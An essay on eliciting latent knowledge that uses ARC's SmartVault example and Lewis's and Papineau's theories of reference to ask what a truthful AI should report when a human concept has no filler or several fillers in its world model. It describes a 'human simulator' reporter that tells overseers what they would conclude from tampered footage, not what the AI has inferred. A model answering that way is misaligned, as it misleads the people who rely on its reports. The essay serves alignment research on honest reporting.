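# What a truthful AI should say when nothing, or more than one thing, fits a human concept

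## The vault, the reporter and the assumed translation

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it has worked out about the world, including things they cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People ask about diamonds, robbers or chairs in their own words, but the AI may describe the world in different terms. The researchers who posed the problem assumed that a correct translation from the AI's terms into human ones always exists. If not, it is unclear what a truthful AI should say. Nothing in its description of the world may match the word "diamond", or two different things may fit the word equally well. There may also be a fake that no one can distinguish from the diamond by observation.

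The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from theft. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to combine the building's many actuators to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

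Some actions lead to footage of a diamond on its pedestal when the real one has gone, because somebody may have left a fake there or tampered with the camera. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC wants a method that works even against plans too sophisticated for any set of sensors to expose. So it proposes asking, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter, which is an extra output of the predictor's network, answers using what the predictor has computed.

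Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must have something to report. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber has tampered with it, it has presumably registered the tampering in some way, because the tampering produces the footage. They put "know" in quotation marks in this argument, and I think they are right to be cautious.

The argument shows that information about the tampering is somewhere in the predictor's computation, but not that this information takes the form of a variable for tampering or for diamonds.

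### Two reporters with the same training score

People can't label the hard cases because they don't know the answers themselves, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot, and people answer the questions. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly once a stronger AI takes over.

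To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend on it, together with the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables it depends on. The predictor's net is its world model, its internal description of what exists and how those things behave. The kinds of things and variables in such a description make up an ontology, and the human's ontology may differ from the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network will be this tidy, but they would find it odd if a method that worked on messy networks failed on a simple one.

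Write *v* for the values that the predictor infers for all its nodes, and *o* for the part of *v* that consists of the actions and the footage. Let *h* be a node in the human's net, say the one for where the diamond is. Two reporters could then fill in *h*:

- The direct translator computes *h* = *f*(*v*), where *f* is the function that matches the predictor's variables to the human concept.
- The human simulator computes *h* = *g*(*o*), where *g* gives whatever a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone.

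When a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an old picture, *f*(*v*) is "inside a robber's pack" and *g*(*o*) is "inside the SmartVault". In the training data, though, people can always tell what happened, so *f*(*v*) = *g*(*o*), and the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

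Christiano and colleagues argue that even if training favors simpler solutions, it may not settle on the direct translator, because imitating people becomes simpler than translating once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept looks in the predictor's variables. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, whereas the predictor can grow with no obvious limit, and *f* may have to grow with it. They also consider other remedies, including penalties on computation time and on inconsistent answers, and find a possible way around each, though they call one of these arguments "very far from watertight".

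### From positions in space to "where is the diamond"

All of that concerns which function training will find. Christiano and colleagues assume that *f* exists, and they give an example of how it might work. The human's node for the diamond's location has values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The reporter goes through the positions, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that position, and sets the human's node to that value.

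This translates places well enough, but it leaves "diamond" untranslated. The search works only if some value of a position node already counts as a diamond and the search finds just one. Christiano and colleagues touch on the second condition in a footnote, saying that a realistic human model couldn't represent the matter with a single node because there isn't always a single diamond whose location is unknown. If there are two ordinary diamonds in the building, the asker can easily say which one she means. That doesn't help if the doubt is about what counts as a diamond.

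Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely why a function like *f* should exist for every human concept. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both make good predictions because each corresponds in some way to reality. Direct translation would then go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* presents the same picture, in which both nets "reflect some underlying reality" and a way to map between them exists, although ARC doesn't know how to carry it out.

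The step from reality to the human's net looks like the weaker one. A model can predict well as a whole and still contain a node that corresponds to nothing, so the success of both nets doesn't guarantee an *f* for every node. The pointers problem, an older statement of the difficulty, allows for this. It is the question of which functions of which variables "(if any)" in the environment or in another world model correspond to the variables in an agent's own. Christiano and colleagues quote it and consider it essentially equivalent to their problem, but they proceed as though every variable had a counterpart.

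### The restriction to clear cases

ARC has a methodological reason for proceeding that way. It runs its research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where the method fails. A failure counts only if the AI gives an unambiguously bad answer despite knowing better. Likewise, the formal goal is that the trained system should never give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer *A′*.

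The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no definition of knowledge to go with this, so an appendix lists signs of a convincing case. In such a case, the question is plainly about something in the world, and *A* and *A′* are very different answers to it. The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand. The AI can predict how people would use the relevant words, even in hypothetical situations. Some feature of its computation also tracks the thing and improves the AI's predictions. On its website, ARC describes the goal more briefly as honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known by the model.

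Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. Their central cases include a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original. They don't require a solution to ELK to handle a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

ARC's appendix on narrow elicitation discusses some borderline cases. Suppose someone replaces a chair bit by bit within a minute. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it would be clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Or suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a correct answer to "is that really a strawberry?", since nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. It does expect the AI to tell whether a strawberry was picked from a plant or came about in some other way. Both examples replace the question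 of what the object is with the question of why it looks as it does. This is a sensible retreat, and it can work even if the asker couldn't understand the full explanation, because ARC would accept the answer that something incomprehensible happened.

Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is the hardest of ARC's examples. In this example, an AI attributes flu to viruses, while its human overseers attribute it to miasma. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for such clusters, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present. If someone poisoned the guests instead, ARC would like it to say that there was none. ARC offers this as an intuition with unclear boundaries. It would never accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to an ELK method, because the human concept isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements.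 It regards the right behaviour here as a question for philosophy, not machine learning.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such questions can safely be left out. They argue that an AI that keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser can leave the hard questions to them, and that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This is persuasive when the ambiguity arises because the world has become strange, but the miasma case is different. A flu outbreak after a party is an ordinary event, and the question about it is still unclear because of a problem with the asker's concept.

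### Without the assumption

If *f* may not exist or may not be unique, we need to treat three situations separately. We can think of a word as having a role, which is the set of things speakers believe about whatever it names.

A role is empty when nothing in the AI's world model comes close enough to satisfying it. The human node is then not a function of anything in that model, so the direct translator has nothing to compute. The human simulator still produces an answer because it needs only the footage. ARC's formal goal gives little guidance here, because it forbids only an answer that the AI knows to be worse than another. If neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly better, it permits both.

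The atom-by-atom theft shows how two functions could fill the same role. Let *f*₁ follow the original carbon atoms and *f*₂ follow the crystal that has stood on the pedestal all along. For any diamond that people have watched, the two give the same location. After the slow theft, *f*₁ gives "inside a robber's pack" and *f*₂ gives "inside the SmartVault". Either could arguably be the translation of "where is the diamond", and the asker may never have thought anything that decides between them.

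A fake diamond raises a different difficulty. The real diamond and *f* both exist, but the world model also contains a stand-in that matches the diamond on every observation people can make. If the thief took the diamond and left glass, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is false, and people don't need a theory of meaning to see that. But they lack the evidence to train a reporter to follow the diamond rather than the stand-in.

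### Truthful and honest

An answer is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it is what the speaker believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make both notions exact with the help of two causal models, which are diagrams much like Bayes nets. *M*\* records how the world really works, and *M*ᴬ records how the AI takes it to work. Suppose someone asks about a variable *Y* and the AI answers *y*. The answer is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if and only if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

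Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes),

with both probabilities taken from *M*ᴬ. An honest answer, in other words, is the speaker's best guess.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap between honesty and truth with football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats their call when they are wrong. He is honest, but what he says is false. Another has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, this time because his model of the world is bad.

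Both referees know what offside means, but truthfulness and honesty can also differ when the speaker doesn't share the asker's concept. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks a doctor who thinks in terms of viruses whether there was miasma there. If she says yes, she correctly conveys that the illnesses had a common source, but she isn't saying what she believes, because she doesn't believe in miasma. If she says no, she is sincere, but the asker may well conclude that the ten fell ill by coincidence. Whether either answer is true depends on what "miasma" refers to, if it refers to anything.

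The definitions that Friedl and colleagues give don't cover this case, because they assume that *M*\* and *M*ᴬ contain the same variables. If *Y* is missing from *M*ᴬ, neither probability in the inequality exists, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest. An answer can still be truthful if *Y* is in *M*\*. An AI with no variable for diamonds could say "yes" because people would say it, and be right, without any belief about diamonds. If *Y* is also missing from *M*\*, the definition of truthfulness doesn't apply either. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap among their limitations and leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's world model. They also assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, which excludes doubly filled roles. Their impossibility theorem is therefore relevant to the fake, where the concept has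 a counterpart in the AI's model and the difficulty is making the reporter use it.

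## What it takes to fill the role of a concept

Whether there was miasma at the party depends on what was in the air and on what something must be like to count as miasma. The American philosopher David Lewis worked out a general way to state such conditions. His method suits words that get their meaning from a body of claims, whether a scientific theory or just what everybody knows about a subject. It also defines precisely what it means for something to fill a role.

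### The detective's story

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces the method with a murder mystery. A detective assembles everyone in the drawing room of a country house and tells a long story to explain Mr. Body's death. He says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Body. Seventeen years ago, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Last week, Y and Z conferred in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y went to the attic and set a time bomb. Seventeen minutes later, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe.

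The detective never explains who X, Y and Z are. His listeners have never heard these names, and they know only what they gather from the story. They already understand his other words, such as "attic", "partner" and "because". Lewis calls the new names T-terms, because a theory introduces them, and the words the listeners already understood O-terms. O-terms are old terms, and they needn't describe anything observable.

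Now suppose the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. Lewis argues that they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identities follow from how the detective introduced the names and from the facts about the three people, so the listeners aren't adopting them for simplicity or convenience. If Lewis is right, and an AI's world model contained exactly one kind of thing that fitted everything people say about diamonds, the AI would likewise have to translate "diamond" as that kind of thing.

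### From the story to a definition

The method has three steps.

1. Collect everything that people say with the new words and join it into one long sentence, the postulate. Write it as *T*[*t*], where *t* is the list of new words. For the detective, *t* is X, Y, Z.
2. Replace each new word with a variable. The result, *T*[*x*], contains only old words and variables, as in "*x*₁ was Body's partner, *x*₂ went to the attic at 11:17", and so on.
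3. Ask which things satisfy *T*[*x*]. Any list of things that does is a realization of the theory.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, then borrows two sentences from earlier philosophers to separate what the theorist claims about the world from what he does to give the new words a meaning. The Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey, is

∃*x* *T*[*x*],

or in words, "there are some things that fit the whole story". The detective could have opened with "There exist X, Y and Z such that..." and explained the death just as well. Any conclusion in the old vocabulary that follows from the postulate also follows from the Ramsey sentence. But the new words no longer occur in it, so it can't help anyone to understand them.

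The Carnap sentence, named after Rudolf Carnap, is

∃*x* *T*[*x*] → *T*[*t*],

or "if any things fit the story, then X, Y and Z do". It ties the new words to the story without implying anything in the old vocabulary except truths of logic. Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are equivalent to the postulate.

For "diamond", the Ramsey sentence might be "there is a kind of stone that consists of carbon, cuts glass and sparkles". The Carnap sentence would be "if there is such a kind, diamond is such a kind". Someone who suspects that diamonds are a hoax can accept the Carnap sentence and reject the Ramsey sentence.

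Lewis thinks that the Carnap sentence is too weak. By using X, Y and Z as ordinary names, the detective implies that exactly one trio fits his story. So Lewis replaces the Carnap sentence with two conditionals. If exactly one list of things satisfies *T*[*x*], the new words name the things on that list, and if not, they name nothing. The pair is equivalent to a definition:

*t* = the unique *x* such that *T*[*x*].

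In words, X, Y and Z are the one trio that fits the story.

The role of a word is then the condition that *T*[*x*] places on whatever the word names, and a filler is something that satisfies this condition. If a theory introduces several words at once, their roles depend on each other, so that to be X is to be the first member of a trio that satisfies the theory. Lewis points out that such words either all name something or all name nothing. If common-sense psychology turned out to be badly wrong, "pain" and "belief" would both name nothing. "Theft" and "owner" are probably connected in the same way. An AI would find no thefts in a world model that had nothing like ownership, however carefully it tracked the stone.

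Defining a word by a theory doesn't make the theory true by definition. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) shows why with the word "atom". Suppose the defining claims are that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that each element has its own species of them, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. People discovered empirically that such things exist, and the definition settles only what to call them. Papineau adds that people can accept the definition without believing the theory, and that they rely on the definition when they deny that the things exist. So an AI could understand a question about miasma without having miasma in its world model. It would need only to know the role and understand the old words in which people state it.

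Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, concedes that defining new words by their roles in a theory gives them reference only if some older words already have it. If every word is new at once, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory in countless ways, so the theory doesn't settle what its words refer to. An AI with an unfamiliar ontology could use this method to find what fills the role of "diamond", but only if something else had already settled what "carbon", "cuts" and "glass" refer to.

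Nobody introduced the word "diamond" by telling a story that defined its role, so the role has to be found some other way. Lewis faces the same problem with words for mental states. He says that no genius actually invented a theory of beliefs and pains, but that the words may mean just what they would have meant if one had. In 1972, he proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he admits that this makes the job sound too easy. People can tell whether a particular explanation fits common-sense psychology, much as they can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but they can't state the principles they are using. The same is probably true of "diamond", so an AI would have to infer much of the role from people's judgments about cases.

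### One realization, none or several

In the 1970 paper, Lewis separates three cases. If a theory has exactly one realization, he and Carnap agree that the new words name the things in that realization.

If a theory has no realization, the Carnap sentence leaves open what the theory's words name. Lewis thinks they name nothing, because the theorist introduced them as names for things that fit the theory, and no such things exist. We readily say the same of "phlogiston". Lewis adds that the words still have a meaning, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing, but we know what it would name if Venus had a moon.

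In the third case, the detective's story turns out to be true of Green, White and Scarlet as well as of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. The Carnap sentence implies that X, Y and Z are one of the two trios but doesn't determine which. Lewis sees only arbitrary ways to choose, and he is unwilling to let an arbitrary choice fix the names' meaning, because we seem to understand the words of a true theory without making one. He concludes that the names don't refer to anyone and that the story is false, since "the occupant" of a role doesn't pick anyone out when two people occupy it.

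This verdict is harsh for a story that is true of two trios, and Lewis makes it depend on a claim about science. He thinks theorists can count a theory with several realizations as a failure if they can reasonably hope to avoid such theories, and he knows of nothing in how scientists propose theories to suggest that they don't hope for this. They don't have to rule out every possible second realization, because it is enough that the actual world doesn't contain one. A stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

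The hope seems less reasonable for everyday words. A physicist who finds that two quantities fit her definition can revise it before she publishes. People who ask about diamonds have never compared their word with an AI's list of kinds and have had no reason to make it precise enough to pick out just one.

Lewis treats his rule as an empirical hypothesis about language and describes a test. He would take some people who accept a theory and convince them that it has two realizations. If they then call the theory false, his account is right, and if they call it true, Carnap's is. If they can't decide, usage doesn't settle the question, and the two accounts are rival proposals for making usage more definite.

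Lewis later changed his mind. In 1984, he allowed that when two candidates fit a description equally well, the word "refers equally to both". He called this moderate indeterminacy, because the rival interpretations have much in common. In *Reduction of Mind*, he explicitly retracts his old rule and says that if two things occupy a role, it might be better, "sometimes or always", to say that the name is ambiguous in reference. He leans the same way about "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. He credits the idea to Hartry Field, who held that a word can refer partially to each of two things.

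Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, settles on a compromise. If the realizations are very different, the word names nothing. If they are similar enough, its reference is indeterminate between them. In intermediate cases, it is indeterminate which of these two verdicts applies.

Lewis doesn't argue for the change at any length, but one of his earlier examples helps explain it. In 1972, he mentioned that the two trios might overlap, as with Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock is Y in both, but under the old rule Y still names nobody, so it isn't true that Y is Peacock. Yet Peacock went to the attic and set the bomb whichever trio we choose, and it would be strange to let her go because we can't tell which accomplices the detective meant. The later view avoids this result, since the ambiguity of the name doesn't matter if both ways of resolving it pick out the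 same person.

### Near fillers

On the account so far, a single false detail leaves every new word without a referent. Suppose the detective should have said that Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Nobody fits the story as he told it, but one trio fits it if the time is corrected or left out. Lewis calls this trio a near-realization. He says the names should refer to the nearest realization, as long as it is near enough and no other is equally near. He says nearness is hard to analyze but easy to understand. Near-realizations matter a great deal in practice if, as he thinks, scientific theories often have them and rarely have perfect realizations.

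In the 1970 paper, Lewis suggests something slightly different. Given a theory *T*, he suggests finding a weaker theory *T*′ that follows from *T* and whose realizations are exactly the near-realizations of *T*. We can then treat *T*′ as the theory that introduced the words, and the rest of *T* as further claims about the things they name. This makes the definition easier to state, but the drawback is that *T*′ may have two realizations when one trio misses a single detail and another misses two. Under the 1972 rule, the words would name the members of the closer trio.

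By 1994, Lewis was putting this in terms of what deserves a name. An analysis may show what it would take to deserve a name perfectly, but "imperfect deservers of the name may yet deserve it well enough". He expects that speakers will not have decided how well is well enough, so the boundary between an imperfect deserver and something that does not deserve the name at all will be vague. A near filler, which satisfies a slightly weakened or corrected version of the role, is an imperfect deserver in this sense.

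Some parts of a role may be too important to give up. Lewis is willing to compromise on much of what people believe about colours, but not on the claims that colours exist and that we can detect them. If the things a theory calls colours changed with every change in the lighting, he would doubt that they deserved the name. In 1972, he also considered whether violating a single claim could be enough to disqualify a state. If the role of "pain" included the claim that nobody ever believes they are in pain when they aren't, and if this claim were important enough, then a state that ever violated it would not even come close to being pain.

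### Which claims define the word

To allow for a few errors, Lewis also suggested replacing the full list of platitudes with a cluster, so that something fills the role if it satisfies most of them. With five platitudes, any three would be enough. Papineau likes the idea but objects that it gives every platitude the same weight, although some surely matter more than others. He also objects that "most", if it means more than half, is an oddly precise cutoff that depends on how we count platitudes. For example, "Diamonds are clear and sparkling" could be one platitude or two.

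Papineau thinks that speakers have usually never settled which of their claims define a word. He sorts the claims they accept into three groups:

- *T*ᵧ ("yes") contains the claims that certainly help to define the word.
- *T*ₚ ("perhaps") contains the claims whose status nobody has settled.
- *T*ₙ ("no") contains the claims that certainly don't help to define it, even though people believe them.

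In many cases, we don't need to decide which claims in the unsettled group, *T*ₚ, belong in the definition. Suppose that only one thing satisfies *T*ᵧ, and that it also satisfies *T*ᵧ and *T*ₚ together. Adding claims from *T*ₚ can rule out candidates but cannot add new ones. Since this candidate still fits when we add all of *T*ₚ, it also fits when we add only some of it. The word therefore names the same thing whichever claims we include.

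The same reasoning applies to speakers who disagree about the definition. A jeweller and a geologist can weigh the claims about diamonds differently and still be talking about the same stones. They are if each speaker's minimal definition picks out only those stones, and the stones satisfy each speaker's maximal definition.

The imprecision can leave reference unsettled in two ways. More than one thing may satisfy *T*ᵧ, so that only some of the claims in *T*ₚ could decide between them. Papineau's examples are "gene", since several kinds of stretches of DNA meet the undisputed criteria, and "mass", since rest mass and relativistic mass both fit Newton's definition. Or something may satisfy *T*ᵧ while nothing satisfies *T*ᵧ and *T*ₚ together, which leaves it indeterminate whether the word names anything. For instance, people once took it for granted that straight lines obey Euclid's geometry.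 When the shortest paths in physical space turned out not to, the old usage didn't determine whether there were no straight lines or whether straight lines weren't Euclidean.

Papineau recommends tightening the definition once such a case is found, but he doubts that one way of doing so is usually more correct than another. His best evidence is the history of the words "caloric" and "electricity". Scientists took both to refer to fluids that flow between bodies, and later found that no such fluids exist. We now say electricity exists but caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects the difference has to do with whether the scientists responsible wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it.

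If he is right, an AI could know everything about heat and about a kettle in 1780 and still be unable to work out whether the kettle contained any caloric, because the people who used the word hadn't decided what would count as caloric.

We can, however, find out how speakers would classify their claims by asking them, as Papineau suggests, what they would say if it turned out that nothing fitted some of their beliefs about diamonds. If they would say there are no diamonds, the failed claims include something essential. If they would say that diamonds exist but aren't quite as they had thought, the claims belong in *T*ₙ. If they are unsure, some of the claims probably belong in *T*ₚ. An AI that could predict these answers would know a lot about the role. ARC lists much the same ability among its signs of a clear case.

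### Five clauses for "diamond"

Papineau suggests a score as an alternative to his three groups. Each claim has a weight, and something qualifies as the referent if the claims true of it have a reasonably high total weight. A small constructed example shows how much the result depends on the weights and on what counts as "reasonably high".

Suppose an AI's world model contains three kinds of stone: carbon crystals that formed deep in the Earth, carbon crystals that people grew in a machine, and cut glass. None is labelled "diamond". The role of "diamond" has five clauses, whose weights add up to 10.

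| Clause | Weight | Mined crystals | Grown crystals | Cut glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consists of crystalline carbon | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Cuts glass easily | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Is clear and sparkles | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Formed deep underground | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Never changes | 1 | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **10** | **9** | **7** | **2** |

Nothing satisfies the last clause. Glass corrodes. Even a mined diamond could in principle turn into graphite, because graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressures, though this would happen far too slowly for anyone to notice.

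If the threshold for "near enough" is 10, nothing fills the role. At 8 or 9, only mined crystals do. At any threshold from 3 to 7, grown crystals qualify too, and at 2 even glass does. (If the clause about carbon were mandatory, glass would never qualify.) Correcting a clause can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. If we change "never changes" to "doesn't change within a human lifetime", mined crystals score 10 and become the only filler at the strictest threshold.

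The count also changes if we keep the threshold at 80% of the total weight and alter one clause:

| Version of the role | Mined crystals | Grown crystals | Cut glass | Fillers at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 90% | 70% | 20% | one |
| "Never changes" has weight 3 | 75% | 58% | 17% | none |
| No clause about forming underground | 87.5% | 87.5% | 25% | two |

In the last row, mined and grown crystals satisfy the role equally well, so the role is doubly filled. Two candidates can also pass the threshold without satisfying the role equally well. With the original weights and a threshold of 7, both kinds of crystal qualify, but mined crystals score higher, so under Lewis's 1972 rule the name refers only to them. If anything above the threshold is an equally good referent, as in his 1970 proposal with the weaker theory *T*′, the name applies to both kinds.

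Speakers probably have not chosen an exact threshold, but Papineau's point still applies. If usage settles only that the threshold is between 8 and 9, the vagueness is harmless, because mined crystals are the only filler wherever the threshold falls in that range. If it could be anywhere from 9 to 10, it is unsettled whether there are any diamonds. If it could be anywhere from 7 to 9, it is unsettled whether grown crystals are good enough, and this affects what "diamond" names unless the word names only whatever scores highest.

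Whether a concept is "empty" or "doubly filled" therefore depends on the stated role and threshold. Two AIs with identical world models would agree about what every stone in the vault consists of, but they could disagree about whether there are any diamonds if one used a threshold of 10 and the other a threshold of 9. Learning more about the stones wouldn't resolve their disagreement, though learning more about how people use the word "diamond" might.

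This doesn't let an AI pick whichever role gives the most convenient answer, because how people use the word is evidence about the weights and the threshold. No ordinary use of "diamond" puts the threshold as low as 2. But usage can vary with the asker's purposes. Someone buying an engagement ring may care a great deal whether the stone formed underground, while an engineer choosing a drill bit may not care. With the weights in the first two tables and an 80% threshold, "diamond" has one filler for the buyer and two for the engineer.

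When two things fill a concept's role, sometimes the best remedy is to add a clause to the role. Lewis gives an extreme example about colour. Suppose that all people say about red is that it is a surface property that causes a certain kind of experience, and all they say about that experience is that red things cause it. Then every colour, paired with the experience it causes, fits the theory as well as red does. Adding an example such as "red is the colour of pillar boxes" removes the ambiguity, but only for people who know what colour pillar boxes are, and Lewis observes that they are green in Ballybunion, Ireland. A clause that picks out a single filler for one asker's word may therefore not be part of the role that word has for the wider community.

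### Things and the variables that represent them

A filler of the diamond role is a kind of stone in the world as the AI models it, not a variable inside the AI's network. The network may have a variable that tracks where the diamond is, but that variable doesn't cut glass, sparkle or consist of carbon, so it fits hardly any of the role.

Some roles are filled by things inside a machine, which makes it easy to confuse what fills a concept's role with the variable a network uses to track it. One example in Lewis's 1970 paper is a theory of how a machine works, made up of laws such as "when the machine is in state 1, this input puts it into state 2 and produces that output". The theory leaves open what the states are. Later, someone describes the machine's mechanism, and we find that certain combinations of moving parts, currents and voltages obey the laws. A complete description can also show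 that no other combinations do. These combinations fill the roles because the theory was about the machine's internal states. "The variable that the network uses to keep track of the diamond" has a role of this sort, but "diamond" doesn't.

We can ask whether an AI's world model contains anything that fills the human role, and which parts of its network carry the information about that filler. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A network might track a single stone with two variables, one for each camera, but that wouldn't mean that two things fill the role of "diamond". A single variable might also respond to mined and grown crystals alike, even if the rest of the model distinguishes between them.

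Even when a role does concern a machine's insides, counting the parts can be misleading. Lewis imagines two mechanical calculators of the same design. When they add a column of figures, the amount to carry goes into one of two registers, depending on the position of a switch. If one machine is using register A and the other register B, different things seem to be doing the same job. Lewis recommends a broader description, in which the job belongs to the state of whichever register the switch selects. That state is the single filler of the role in both machines, even when they are using different registers.

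## Absent from the world, absent from the model, or spread over many variables

Suppose an engineer searches the predictor's model of the vault for something that fills the role of "diamond" and finds nothing. She might conclude that the role is empty, but there are four possible explanations:

- Spread: no single variable stands for the diamond, but a function of many variables does. The role has a filler, and she missed it because she checked the variables one at a time.
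- Local absence: the model contains diamonds, but none in this vault.
- Empty role: the model implies that nothing anywhere satisfies the role, even nearly enough.
- Silence: the model predicts the footage without representing diamonds at all. It doesn't imply that they exist, and it doesn't imply that they don't.

### Telling the four apart

Three questions are enough to tell these cases apart if we can state the role in words whose translation is already settled. As before, *v* stands for the values of all the predictor's variables.

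1. If we fixed every variable in *v*, would that settle whether anything satisfies the role? If not, the model is silent. If so, some function takes us from *v* to the answer, and the concept is spread if that function needs many variables.
2. Given the values that the predictor has inferred, does anything in the vault satisfy the role? If so, the answer to "is there a diamond?" is "yes".
3. If nothing in the vault does, does anything elsewhere? If so, this is a local absence, and the answer is a plain "no". If not, the role is empty.

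If a concept is spread over many variables in the model, the truthful answer can be either "yes" or "no", because how the model represents diamonds doesn't affect whether there is one on the pedestal.

Fixing every variable also distinguishes a concept that is absent from the model from ordinary uncertainty. If a predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond is still there, each complete set of values settles whether it is, and the only uncertainty is about which set is correct. The predictor has no such probability to report when the concept is absent from the model. The definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues give also can't be applied in that case, because it needs a variable for the question to be about. If the concept is instead spread over many variables, we can add the function's output to the model as a new variable and apply the definition to it.

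Silence is harder to distinguish from an empty role, because the engineer finds no filler in either case. The difference is whether the model rules one out. Suppose something must be a heat-carrying fluid to count as caloric. A model that represents heat as the motion of molecules, and includes everything in the kettle, implies that there is no such fluid. A model that only relates the burner's setting to the time the water takes to boil also has no variable for caloric, but it is compatible with caloric existing or not existing.

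Nobody can check every state of a large network, so in practice we would need indirect evidence. One of ARC's signs of knowledge is a feature of the AI's computation that tracks diamonds and improves its predictions. Finding such a feature would be strong evidence that the AI should not stay silent about diamonds, but failing to find one would prove little, because the feature might be a complicated function that nobody thought to try.

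A reporter that confuses these cases can mislead people in several ways.

| Actual situation | Mistaken for | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Empty role | The reporter denies that diamonds exist while one is on the pedestal. |
| Local absence | Empty role | A thief has the diamond, but the owner hears that there was never anything to steal. |
| Empty role | Local absence | The asker hears that this kettle contains no caloric and tries another kettle. |
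| Silence | Local absence | The owner hears that the diamond has gone, although the predictor has worked out nothing about it. |
| Silence | Spread | The reporter fits a function to the easy cases and presents its output as the predictor's finding. |

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a related distinction between changes of belief. An ontic shift is a change of mind about whether a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. An ontological shift concerns a whole class of things, as when someone decides that there is no such thing as dogs. Learning of a theft would be an ontic shift, and giving up belief in miasma would be an ontological one. The essay also counts radically revising one's idea of what dogs are as an ontological shift, but a reporter has to treat that case differently because there may still be dogs after the revision.

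### Carbon after the discovery of the nucleus

Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer is an example of such a revision. It is an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses this goal because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

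Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their AI represents each atom as a token with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. To measure diamond, the AI counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

Now suppose the AI learns nuclear physics and switches to a model with protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type-6 tokens, so nothing counts as diamond under the old rule. The common-sense repair is to treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and a bond as a pair of shared electrons. The AI can then count diamonds again, using a function of many more variables. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for doing it in general.

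Arbital also describes an AI that can't take this step because its programmers have restricted it to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. To explain the results of nuclear experiments, it supposes that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the AI's webcam shows. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. In effect, its goal covers only diamonds made of fundamental carbon. A reporter with the same fault would report that the untouched diamond in the vault had ceased to exist on the day the predictor began to model protons.

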